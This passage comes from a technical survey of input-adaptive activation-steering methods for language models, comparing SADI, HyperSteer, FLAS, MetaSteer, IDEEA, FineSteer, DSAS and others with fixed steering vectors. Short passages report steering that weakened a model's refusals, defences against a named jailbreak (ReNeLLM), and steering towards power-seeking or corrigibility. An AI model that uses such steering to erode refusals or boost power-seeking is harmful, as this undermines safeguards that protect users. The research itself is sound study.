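An early statement of the case for adapting to the input came in October 2024 from Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*. They argued that a fixed vector can point away from the meaning of the current input and so harm the model's answer. Their method, SADI, first averages the differences over contrast pairs and finds the K entries where the average is largest. It stores only the positions of these entries, as a mask M that is 1 at the chosen entries and 0 elsewhere. When an input arrives, SADI changes its activations A to

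A′ = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and δ is the strength. The added vector is thus a copy of the input's own activations at the chosen entries, with zeros everywhere else. It needs neither contrast prompts for the current input nor a trained network.

On seven multiple-choice tasks with Llama 2 7B, SADI averaged 70.1% when it changed the outputs of attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens. Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses a fixed vector, averaged 68.4%, and the unsteered model averaged 64.9%. But SADI averaged only 66.1% when it changed the hidden states (the activations that pass from layer to layer), so adapting to the input was not enough by itself to beat a fixed vector.

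A more controlled test kept the mask and replaced the input's activations with the average difference. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 69.4% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, and from 78.8% to 71.2% on COPA, which asks about causes and effects. The drop was 2.5 points or less on the other three tasks. However, the fixed vector in this test was weak, since Contrastive Activation Addition had reached 74.7% on StoryCloze and 75.2% on COPA.

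SADI's formula also moves each chosen entry further from zero, whatever its sign. If the wanted behaviour goes with a high value and the input's value is negative, SADI makes it more negative. This amplification can help when the model already partly represents the right answer, but otherwise there is no reason to expect it to move the model towards that answer.

### Generating a vector from a description

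Learn-to-Steer has to learn each behaviour from its own training vectors. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a single hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another network, to produce vectors for thousands of concepts. It takes a written steering instruction, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and produces a vector to add to the model's activations. The training loss is the error in predicting a response that follows the instruction, so training needs example responses but no target vectors.

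Sun and colleagues built three versions. The first takes only the steering instruction, so it produces the same vector for every user prompt. The second also takes the text of the prompt. The third uses cross-attention, which lets one network draw on the activations of another, to access what the steered model computes from the prompt. Comparing them helps separate the value of training on many concepts from the value of adapting to the input.

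They trained on up to 16,000 steering instructions from AxBench and tested two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. The table gives a judge model's combined score, out of 2, for concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. "Seen" concepts appeared in training, but with different user prompts.

| Method | Direction depends on prompt | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
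| Difference of means | No | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | No | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | No | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with prompt text | Yes | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with activations | Yes | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Instruction in the prompt, no steering | – | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

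In the smaller model, HyperSteer without the user's prompt scored 0.512, only matching ReFT-r1, which trains a separate direction for each concept. With access to the model's activations, HyperSteer scored 0.742. This increase is stronger evidence for adapting to the input than a comparison with the difference of means would be, because a learned generator that beats an average may owe much of its advantage to training. Training a fixed direction instead of averaging raised the score from 0.178 to 0.509, a larger gain than adapting to the input provided.

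The comparison between versions isn't perfectly controlled, because cross-attention adds parameters as well as information. Giving the network the prompt's text, which changes fewer other things, raised the score on seen concepts by only 0.035 in the smaller model and 0.091 in the larger one, and on unseen concepts by 0.107 and 0.127.

It is also unclear how much the direction needs to change. Sun and colleagues found that the cross-attention version of HyperSteer produced vectors for the same concept that were closely aligned across prompts. Since HyperSteer can change a vector's length as well as its direction, some of the benefit may come from choosing a suitable strength for each prompt.

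### Flow-based steering

The methods described so far each add one vector to an activation. A flow instead moves the activation in several small steps and can change direction after each one. *Flow matching*, a technique from image generation, trains a network to carry samples from one distribution to another in this way.

*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses flow matching to move activations associated with long-winded reasoning towards those associated with concise reasoning. Its argument against fixed directions is that adding the same vector to every activation moves the mean of the distribution but leaves its shape unchanged, whereas a flow can match the whole distribution. A fixed vector therefore can't turn one distribution into the other if their shapes differ, but this matters for steering only if the difference in shape affects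 what the model writes.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) apply flows to truthfulness in *TruthFlow*. For each question, they computed the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer in Llama 2 7B, then plotted the differences in two dimensions. Many followed the overall trend, but others pointed against it. Random variation around one shared direction would also produce some differences that point against the trend, so the plot doesn't show that those questions need different steering directions.

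Their method starts from the activation at the last token of the question, h, and trains a network to turn it into that question's own difference, d. On a straight path from h to d, the point at time t is

z(t) = (1 − t)h + td

and the network learns to predict the velocity d − h from z(t) and t. For a new question the correct answer is unknown, so the system starts at h and follows the predicted velocities until t = 1. The end point is the steering vector, which the system adds at every token. The flow computes the vector here, but the final intervention is still a single addition.

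Before adding the vector, the system removes what the researchers regard as noise by keeping only the vector's components along the k directions that account for most of the differences in the training data. If the differences share a strong common direction, the first of these k directions will be close to their average. With k = 1, the method would then use a fixed direction whose strength and sign depend on the question, while a larger k allows the direction itself to change. Wang, Cao and colleagues agree that single differences are noisy, but they think a network can recover a useful part of the variation. They report more truthful answers to open-ended questions on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and gains on other hallucination benchmarks without retraining.

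Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, combine the flow with a written concept, as in HyperSteer. Their method, FLAS, moves the activation itself along the flow. A network v takes the current activation hₖ, the time and the concept c, and the update is

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

N is the number of steps, three by default, and T controls the strength. If v always returned the same vector for a concept, the steps would add up to T times that vector, which is ordinary steering with a fixed direction. Fixed directions are a special case of FLAS, and training can move away from them where that improves the predicted text.

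On AxBench, FLAS scored 1.015 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.113 in the larger one on concepts it had not seen in training. The difference of means scored 0.178 and 0.322, even though it had examples of the concepts it was tested on. FLAS also beat HyperSteer. It used the same T for every concept, whereas fixed directions on AxBench need a strength tuned separately for each concept.

Jin and colleagues' method beat putting the instruction in the prompt by a wide margin in the smaller model (1.015 against 0.762) but by only 0.022 in the larger one. That is less than half the uncertainty they report for the smaller model's score, about 0.05 either way. The methods were also tested on different concepts. AxBench's list of unseen concepts wasn't public, so Jin and colleagues selected 100 of their own and took the other methods' scores from earlier papers.

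The tests of FLAS itself used the same concepts throughout. Using one step instead of three lowered the smaller model's score from 1.015 to 0.837, so changing direction along the way helped. The total change also varied within a single text, with an average cosine of only 0.29 between the changes at different tokens. But the tests did not include a version trained with a velocity that ignores the activation, so they don't show how much of the score comes from adapting to the input. FLAS also has 97.6 million trained parameters in the smaller model, which slows generation and means an auditor must examine a network instead of a single vector.

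### Fixed weights with changing effects

Jafari and colleagues adapt to the input without predicting a vector. MetaSteer changes the weights that the model uses in attention, the operation that determines how much each token draws on the others. At each layer it alters four weight matrices, each according to

W′ = W + λAB^T

A and B are narrow trained matrices, and λ is the strength. Training uses pairs of responses to the same instruction and concept, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. After training, the altered weights stay fixed for all inputs and concepts.

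The effect still varies because attention multiplies activations from different tokens together, so the same change in the weights can make a token draw on different parts of different prompts. As with Learn-to-Steer, the direct change for each matrix is limited to combinations of the same few directions, and the input determines only how much of each to use. Later layers can make these changes more varied.

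In six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, MetaSteer scored between 1.51 and 1.62 on AxBench for unseen concepts, compared with 0.97 to 1.53 for the reference method of putting the instruction in the prompt. It also did better in all six models on a test of answering in a chosen language, and about equally well on a test of personality traits.

These results include no direct comparison between MetaSteer and a fixed direction. Prompting beat fixed directions in the AxBench results above, which makes it likely that MetaSteer would beat them too. But MetaSteer trains weights throughout the model, while a conventional steering vector acts at one layer, so even a direct comparison would not isolate the effect of adapting to the input. MetaSteer's average effect on the activations also resembles a fixed direction more for some concepts than for others. In a safety test, it weakened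 the model's refusals in some contexts, so its ability to follow new instructions extends to harmful ones.

### The layer can depend on the input too

Apart from SADI and MetaSteer, most of these methods choose a layer in advance and change only what they add there. Gadgil and colleagues write this family as

h′ = h + αg(x)

where g turns an input x into a vector. A fixed direction is the case in which g is constant. Switching a fixed direction on or off is the case in which g(x) is either v or zero, and Learn-to-Steer allows g to vary freely within the limits of its network. The formula leaves out the possibility that the best layer also changes.

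They tested this with 13 behaviours in two text-only models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using the averaged vectors of Contrastive Activation Addition. For each input, they found the layer where the preference for the wanted answer rose most steeply with α. On average, this layer was 3.8 layers from the best single layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Using each input's best layer increased the average effect by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

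Those gains are upper bounds, because they require trying every layer and knowing which answer is wanted. To choose a layer in practice, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small classifier that predicts the best one from the prompt. Steering at the predicted layer beat steering at a fixed layer across the models and behaviours they tested, both with averaged vectors and with vectors from Learn-to-Steer. A system can therefore get some of the benefit of adapting to the input without computing any new direction, by storing one averaged vector per layer and choosing where to add it.

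## Intermediate designs: a few stored directions, or one direction at varying strength

Many steering methods lie between a single vector for all inputs and a new vector for each one. They add a vector of the form

v(x) = w₁(x)v₁ + w₂(x)v₂ + … + wₖ(x)vₖ

where the directions v₁ to vₖ are fixed in advance and only the weights depend on the input x. One direction with a constant weight is ordinary steering with a fixed direction. If the weight varies, the direction stays the same but its strength changes. With several directions, a method can pick one or mix them. Even Learn-to-Steer fits the formula, with a constant and 100 directions. On this view the choice is one of degree: how many directions to store, and how freely the input can combine them.

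### How IDEEA builds a pool

Wang and colleagues argue that the activations for one concept occupy several separate regions, and that the best direction differs between them. Their method, IDEEA, stores a small pool of directions for each of a number of attention heads:

1. Run the model on examples that show the concept and examples that violate it, and record the output of every attention head at the last token.
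2. Fit a linear classifier to each head's activations and keep the K heads whose classifiers best separate the two kinds of example. Many heads do no better than chance.
3. In each of these heads, divide the positive activations into n clusters and the negative activations into n clusters, with n between 2 and 6.
4. Pair each negative cluster with one positive cluster and subtract the negative centre from the positive one, which gives n directions. Of all n! possible pairings, keep the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity with one another.
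5. While the model writes, pick one of the n directions in each head according to the current activation, scale it and add it.

Suppose a head has negative clusters centred at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and positive clusters centred at (3, 1) and (3, 3). Pairing each negative cluster with the nearer positive one gives the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.80. Swapping the pairs gives (3, 3) and (3, −3), which are perpendicular. IDEEA therefore keeps (3, 1) and (3, −1). If the clusters are equally large, averaging the two directions gives the same fixed direction, (3, 0), for either pairing.

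There are two rules for picking a direction. The nearest-cluster rule finds the closest cluster centre and uses the direction of its pair. The min-perp rule uses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, which is meant to preserve the activation's original meaning. The rules can give different directions for the same activation. For (0.5, 3.5), the closest centre is (0, 4), so nearest-cluster uses (3, −1), but min-perp uses (3, 1) because its perpendicular component is smaller (2.83 against 3.11).

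Each head's direction is chosen separately, so there are many more possible interventions than stored directions. The best min-perp setting for Llama 2 7B used 64 heads with five directions each. An auditor could test these 320 stored vectors one by one, but they allow more than 10⁴⁴ combinations.

### Results on truthfulness

Wang and colleagues tested six models on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They scored the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, because a model that refuses every question would otherwise look perfectly truthful. They compared IDEEA with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) and three other methods. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds one fixed direction at each selected attention head. SEA, from *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), multiplies activations by a fixed matrix instead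 of adding a vector. The third adds a fixed direction taken from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, each with its own direction. Wang and colleagues could test this method on only three of the models, because the others had no publicly available autoencoder.

| Method | Intervention | Average gain over no steering |
|---|---|---|
| IDEEA, min-perp | Direction picked by alignment | 34.2% |
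| IDEEA, nearest-cluster | Direction picked by distance | 28.5% |
| SEA | Fixed matrix | 17.4% |
| ITI | One fixed direction per head | 16.2% |
| CAA | One fixed direction at one layer | 10.8% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One fixed direction at one layer | −15.7% (three models) |

Counting the better of its two rules for each model, IDEEA had the best score on four of the six models. SEA had the best score on the other two, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, ITI beat IDEEA's min-perp rule but lost to its nearest-cluster rule.

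The averages also depend heavily on Gemma 2 2B, where min-perp doubled a low starting score, from 0.279 to 0.572. Across the other five models, the average gain is about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA.

ITI is the fairest comparison for the pool itself because it selects heads in the same way but stores only one direction per head. It averaged 0.664 over the six models, compared with about 0.73 for nearest-cluster and 0.75 for min-perp. The pool's advantage is real but smaller than the percentages suggest.

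Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to refusals, which can count as truthful, as can confident statements and careful hedges. They suspect that a single direction easily pushes a model towards refusing. On Llama 2 7B, 31% of answers under ITI were refusals, compared with 8% under min-perp. But the unsteered model refused more often, at 37%, so ITI didn't cause the refusals. ITI instead raised the share of other uninformative answers from under 1% to about 15%. CAA cut refusals to 15% with a single direction, about the same as nearest-cluster's 14%, so reducing refusals doesn't require a pool of directions.

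### More freedom can lower the score

Wang and colleagues also tried removing the fixed pairing, so that each activation's direction was the difference between the centres of its nearest positive and nearest negative clusters. With six clusters on each side, this allows 36 directions per head instead of six. The score was lower than the nearest-cluster method's on all six models, by 0.033 on average. Giving each head its own numbers of positive and negative clusters lowered the score again on all six, to an average of 0.661, which was no better than ITI with a single direction.

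This is roughly what we would expect from the noise argument for averaging. A centre computed from fewer examples is less certain, and the difference between two arbitrary centres may reflect topic or wording more than truthfulness. Requiring the directions to agree filters out some of those differences.

But IDEEA did best on Llama 2 7B with five or six clusters, close to the largest number tested, so fewer directions aren't always better. Free pairing also beat min-perp on three of the six models, so how a method picks a direction can matter as much as which directions are available.

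### Where the pool loses

In the dictator game, a model chooses between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards four traits, such as competitiveness and concern for equality. Nearest-cluster raised the trait scores by 292% on average, ITI by 269% and min-perp by 262%. These percentages are large because two of the starting scores were below 0.09. A system prompt that only named the trait raised the scores by 272%, and one that also described how a person with that trait decides raised them by 460%. The researchers treat the more detailed prompt as an upper bound because it includes their scoring criterion, but a developer who can state the desired rule can also put it in the prompt.

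On toxicity, the pool also did worse than a fixed direction from a better source, a sparse-autoencoder feature. The share of safe responses to malicious prompts was 0.740 without steering, 0.791 with ITI, 0.789 with min-perp, 0.847 with nearest-cluster and 0.917 with the autoencoder feature. But the autoencoder was an unreliable source, because its feature succeeded only 0.2% of the time at turning left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, against 51% for min-perp and 46% for CAA.

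### When a mixture is almost the average

A method can also mix its stored directions instead of picking one. Makarov (2026) studied CHaRS in *One Vector or Many?*. CHaRS clusters toxic and non-toxic activations and computes a displacement Dᵢ for each toxic cluster. It then shifts every activation by a weighted mixture of these displacements, with more weight on clusters closer to the activation.

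Let pᵢ be the share of toxic activations in cluster i. Makarov proves that the displacements, weighted by these shares, average exactly to the ordinary difference of means v, provided that the pairing respects the sizes of the clusters. For an activation h with weights wᵢ(h), it follows that

d(h) − v = Σᵢ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ)Dᵢ

where d(h) is the vector that the method adds. A mixture therefore differs from the fixed direction only where its weights differ from the cluster sizes. In the released version of CHaRS they hardly do, and the average added vector was within 3% of v. Makarov compared CHaRS with adding the difference of means at every layer, using two models, two strengths, and measures of toxicity and fluency. All eight tests found the methods equivalent, within margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for fluency.

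Makarov then built a version with 32 clusters and much sharper weights. At a strength of 3, it left 39% less toxicity than the fixed direction on Gemma-2-2B and 61% less on Granite-3.1-2B. At a strength of 1, the two did not differ significantly. The sharper version's text was somewhat less fluent than the fixed direction's at equal strength. But it was more fluent when Makarov increased the fixed direction's strength enough to match the sharper version's toxicity.

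A large part of the sharper version's gain may come from finding a better fixed vector, so the gain doesn't show that different activations need different directions. As a control, Makarov used the same clusters to build a map that adds nearly the same vector to every token, though that vector isn't the difference of means. This map left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means on both models, which is about three quarters of the sharper version's advantage on Gemma and about half on Granite.

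### FineSteer's mixture for each query

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, cluster the per-input differences themselves. The cluster centres c₁ to cₖ serve as stored directions, and the vector for a query with activation h is

v(h) = α₁(h)c₁ + … + αₖ(h)cₖ + Uβ(h)

A small trained network sets the mixing weights α, which add up to 1. Another trained network sets β, which adds a correction along the main directions in which the differences vary (the columns of U). Training minimises the squared distance between v(h) and the query's own difference.

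FineSteer also has a gate that reduces or prevents steering on ordinary queries. The gate subtracts the average activation for queries that need steering from the current activation, then measures how much of the remainder lies in a small subspace typical of those queries. Weng and colleagues tested each part's contribution on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows truthful answers on TruthfulQA, defences against ReNeLLM (a jailbreak that hides harmful requests inside other tasks) and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

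| Version | TruthfulQA | ReNeLLM | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.41% | 4% | 97% |
| Gate with one fixed direction | 50.86% | 88% | 94% |
| Mixture without the gate | 54.77% | 97% | 34% |
| Full method | 54.28% | 97% | 95% |

Replacing the mixture with one fixed direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 3.4 percentage points. The percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 409, about half the benchmark, so the difference is probably 14 answers and could be due to chance. The mixture had a larger advantage against ReNeLLM. But the gate mattered far more for mathematics, where removing it lowered accuracy from 95% to 34%.

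BiPO, a trained fixed direction, stopped slightly more jailbreaks on average than FineSteer, both on Qwen (99.7% against 99.3%) and on Llama 3.1 8B (99.0% against 98.1%). But it also cut the Llama model's accuracy on ordinary math questions (GSM8K) from 87% to 16%. However, BiPO steers every query, whether or not it needs steering. TruthFlow also steers every query, using a new vector for each one, and it reduced Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K to 0%. Computing the direction from the input therefore doesn't prevent the damage from steering queries that don't need it.

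### A fixed direction in a curved space

The method in *Curveball Steering* stores a single direction in a transformed space rather than in activation space. It transforms the activation using products and powers of its entries, and keeps the combinations that vary most in the training data. It then adds a fixed vector in the transformed space, converts the result back into an activation, and restores the part of the original activation that the transformation left out.

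A simplified version shows why the resulting shift varies. Suppose the transformation squares each entry and steering adds (3, 3) to the squares. An activation of (1, 6) becomes (1, 36), then (4, 39), and taking square roots converts it back to (2, 6.24), a shift of (1, 0.24). Starting from (6, 1), the same procedure gives a shift of (0.24, 1). The cosine between these shifts is only 0.46, although the step in the transformed space is the same.

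The researchers clustered activations for answers that showed no corrigibility to see whether such variation is useful. They computed a direction from each cluster to the corresponding corrigible answers. These directions formed distinct groups, well away from the overall average direction. The clusters were a diagnostic, and the method doesn't use them.

In steering tests on eight traits and two small models, Curveball had a larger effect than a fixed direction in ten of 16 comparisons, a smaller one in five and the same in one. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the fixed direction. But it was much worse than the fixed direction at making the model humorous or rude.

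For corrigibility on that model, the fixed direction did slightly better, raising the probability by 21 points compared with Curveball's 17. The researchers had found the distinct groups of directions for this same model and concept, so different local directions in the data don't guarantee that following them will steer better. On Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball raised the probability of corrigibility by 93 points and the fixed direction raised it by 2. However, the fixed direction had almost no effect on any of the four behaviours tested on that model, so its layer or strength could have been unsuitable.

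### Varying the strength for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, leave the direction alone and vary how strongly to apply it. Their method, DSAS, can be added to almost any steering method. At each layer, it replaces an activation h with

h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

where T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering and g(h) is a number between 0 and 1. With a fixed direction, T(h) = h + αv, so the formula simplifies to

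h′ = h + αg(h)v

The direction is still v, but each token gets its own strength.

The value g(h) comes from a classifier at each layer that estimates how much an activation resembles activations from undesirable text. For toxicity, the researchers trained it on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged the activations over each training sentence because nobody had labelled which words made it toxic, then applied the classifier to single tokens during generation.

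The table shows the average toxicity of responses. For each method, the researchers used the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text) by more than 5% or lowering scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3%. CAST is Lee and colleagues' method of switching steering on or off.

| Model | No steering | CAA | CAA with DSAS | CAST |
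|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.50% | 13.67% | 8.64% | 11.46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.53% | 4.51% | 3.48% | 14.07% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.39% | 14.19% | 9.79% | 11.13% |

DSAS lowered toxicity on all three models without changing CAA's direction at any layer. Because it mostly leaves harmless tokens unchanged, it can use a larger α on the others before general performance drops. Some of the damage blamed on fixed directions therefore comes from applying them at the same strength to every token.

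When DSAS steers several layers, the overall direction can still change a little from token to token. Each layer has its own direction and classifier, so different tokens can receive the layers' directions in different proportions. At any one layer, though, g(h) can only weaken the steering. If v points the wrong way for some input, DSAS can switch it off but can't reverse or replace it. And if toxic and harmless activations are hard for the classifier to separate, g(h) stays near 0.5 for every token and DSAS becomes ordinary steering at half strength.

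### Choosing a strength that lands in a basin

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, choose the steering strength by looking at how the next layers change an activation. They propose that activations lie in basins, regions in which later layers reduce small disturbances instead of amplifying them. On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, and fails if it stops short of the target basin or overshoots it.

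To find the basins, they rotate an activation h towards the steering direction without changing its length. The path is

γ(θ) = |h|(ĥ cos θ + u sin θ)

where ĥ is h scaled to length 1, u is a perpendicular unit vector in the plane of h and the steering direction, and θ is the angle of rotation. They pass points on this path through several layers and measure how fast the output moves as θ changes. Slow movement marks a basin. Their method sets the strength so that the steered activation lands at the slowest point of a neighbouring basin. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, it applies no steering, because the activation is probably already in the target basin.

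They tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese along one fixed direction, the difference between the average activations for the two languages. The table shows the share of next tokens in Chinese and the share in other languages, for 10,000 tokens each from Wikipedia and from general web text. The rest are punctuation and other neutral tokens.

| Strength | Wikipedia: other language | Wikipedia: Chinese | Web: other language | Web: Chinese |
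|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 59.23% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| One tuned value | 11.18% | 68.07% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Set by basin | 10.55% | 69.10% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Best for each token | 4.43% | 79.13% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

Tuning one strength for all tokens produced most of the improvement. Setting the strength by basin helped further, especially on web text, which the researchers hadn't used for tuning. For non-Chinese output, this closed 37% of the remaining gap to the best possible strength on web text, compared with 9% on Wikipedia.

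The bottom row shows the limit of what this direction can do, because it uses the best of the strengths tried for each token. About 4% of tokens still came out in another language, mainly where the model had to finish a partly written word. A different direction might not have helped in those cases either.

### A fixed operator can produce many directions

SEA applies the same rule to every activation but doesn't push them all in the same direction. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* describes projections that keep the components most associated with desirable examples and reduce those associated with undesirable ones. If P is the matrix that does this, the steered activation is Ph, and the shift is

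Ph − h = (P − I)h

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The shift depends on h even though P is fixed. In practice, SEA adds two projections together and rescales the result to the activation's original length, which gives the input further influence over the shift.

Suppose P removes the second and third entries of an activation and keeps the first. It shifts (1, 2, 0) by (0, −2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) by (0, 0, −2), so the two shifts are perpendicular. If P removes only one direction, given by a unit vector u, it shifts an activation h by −(u · h)u. Removing a single direction therefore applies u at a strength whose size and sign depend on the input.

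The examples above show that a matrix can move clusters in different directions, although Wang and colleagues call SEA a "single static operator" and object that it can't send different negative clusters towards different positive ones. But a matrix can't set those directions independently. Apart from the rescaling, the shift for an activation halfway between two others must be halfway between their shifts, whereas IDEEA can switch abruptly from one direction to another. In the TruthfulQA test, SEA beat both IDEEA rules on two models despite this restriction, but it did slightly worse than no steering on Gemma 2 2B.

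Adding a vector and multiplying by a matrix are both special cases of

h′ = Ah + b

If steering replaces an activation h with Ah + b, then setting A = I moves every activation by the fixed vector b, and setting b = 0 moves it by (A − I)h, which depends on h. SADI is an example of the second case, where A is a fixed diagonal matrix with 1 + δ at the selected entries and 1 at the others. This rule is fixed before any input arrives, but the vector it adds differs for almost every activation.

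## Do different inputs give the same direction for a concept?

Storing several directions, or computing a new one for each input, can help only if different inputs need different directions. One can test this by computing per-input differences on many inputs and comparing them. The answer may depend on which inputs one compares. A concept's direction can stay the same across multiple-choice questions but change with the question format, the language or the point reached in a conversation.

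### Agreement within one format

Braun and colleagues measured this in the chat version of Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, one set for each behaviour. They computed each direction at layer 13 from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others at a strength of 1. For each test question they recorded

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the score that the model converts into a probability. Steering raised m on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. The share of these anti-steerable inputs ranged from 3% to 50% between behaviours, and at 50% steering is as likely to move a question the wrong way as the right way.

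How closely the individual difference vectors agree in direction accounts for part of this range. They had high cosine similarity with their average for the six behaviours where steering worked best, but were scattered for the six where it worked worst, with some perpendicular to the average. Across all 36 behaviours, higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

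So did clearer separation between positive and negative activations. Braun and colleagues projected both groups onto the line through their means and computed

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group along the line. Scale the line so that the means lie at 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both are 2, d′ is 1, and (for bell-shaped distributions) a random positive activation lies above a random negative one only 76% of the time.

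The two measures usually rise together, but not always. If every pair differs by exactly v and the questions vary widely along v, directional agreement is 1 but d′ is low.

These results suggest that low agreement is not only noise. Averaging 250 pairs removes nearly all the noise. Even with a noise variance of 15, the average has an expected cosine of 0.97 with v. If the same v suited every question, behaviours with noisy differences should therefore steer about as reliably as the others. A short v could explain a weak effect at a strength of 1, but not why steering moves so many questions the wrong way. Those questions probably don't share one useful direction, or the model responds differently to the same direction on different questions.

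### The same questions in seven formats

Braun and colleagues then built directions from the same questions in seven formats. A format could include the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or any combination of these. If the format included the answer, they read the activation at the answer token. Otherwise they read it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

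| Formats compared | Cosine between their directions |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Both include the answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both include the answer and an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Neither includes the answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |

Sampling error can't explain the low cosines, because repeated samples of 200 to 500 questions in one format gave directions with cosines above 0.99. Braun and colleagues suggest that producing an answer requires different computations from producing the token after it, which would explain why the reading position matters so much.

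Yet the seven directions steered about equally well, although the test questions always had the same plain format. If two vectors of length 1 share a single component and are otherwise perpendicular, a cosine of 0.07 means that the shared component has a length of only 0.26. That component may produce the whole effect, or the two vectors may produce the behaviour by separate routes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that directions for different kinds of refusal typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 but similar effects when amplified.

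The tests covered one model and only multiple-choice questions. Format mattered much less in the story experiments of Scherbakov and colleagues. They presented the same stories in five ways, for example as plain text, as a user's message or as the model's own answer, and the directions had average cosines of about 0.90 to 0.98. But they read the activations over the same story tokens each time and changed only the surrounding text. In the multiple-choice tests, changing the format could also change where the activations were read and which feature separated the two versions, such as an answer letter or an instruction.

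The directions that changed most with format were for concepts describing how a model produces a response: verbosity, mentioning its own training, and working backwards from a goal. Even these had a format agreement of about 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. Directions for contrasts such as comforting versus tormenting, or physical violence versus physical safety, hardly changed.

Language and genre had moderate effects. A direction from stories in one language had a median cosine of about 0.95 with the direction from the other four languages, and a direction from one genre had a median cosine of about 0.92 with the direction from the other nine. With 100 stories per side in each genre and a noise variance of 3, sampling error alone would lower the genre cosine only to about 0.98, so genre itself changes the direction a little.

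A concept's sensitivity to format was almost unrelated to how well its directions agreed across separate samples of stories (the absolute rank correlation was at most 0.13). Testing more inputs in one format is therefore a poor way to predict whether a direction will carry over to another format.

### Vectors that drive a task and vectors that represent it

A direction can be consistent across formats and still be a poor choice for steering. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) distinguished consistency from usefulness for steering in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation between words, such as a word and its opposite, then asked the model to apply the relation to a new word. The study used seven relations in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish,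 and multiple choice. Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

They built two vectors from each prompt, each the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads. The *function vector* uses the heads that do most to cause the right answer. To find these heads, they mismatched the examples in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the relation, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The *concept vector* uses the heads whose outputs are most similar when two prompts share a relation, even if the prompts have different formats. In every model, the top 20 heads chosen by each method had at most four in common.

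Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts in the same type of format had a mean cosine of 0.90. For concept vectors, the same measure was 0.55, so they depended less on format but still carried some information about it.

Function vectors are sums of activations, whereas ordinary steering directions are differences. If both members of a contrast pair have the same format, subtracting one from the other removes much of the format's effect. Directions from contrast pairs could therefore agree across formats better than function vectors do.

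To test steering, the researchers wrote prompts with three examples of one relation and two of translation from English to French. Without steering, the models tended to translate the next word. For example, before steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation of "salty" a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows the largest rises in probability, in percentage points, when the researchers steered the model towards opposites for the same word.

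| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open question, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the bracket that begins an answer. The concept vector made the right English word more likely each time.

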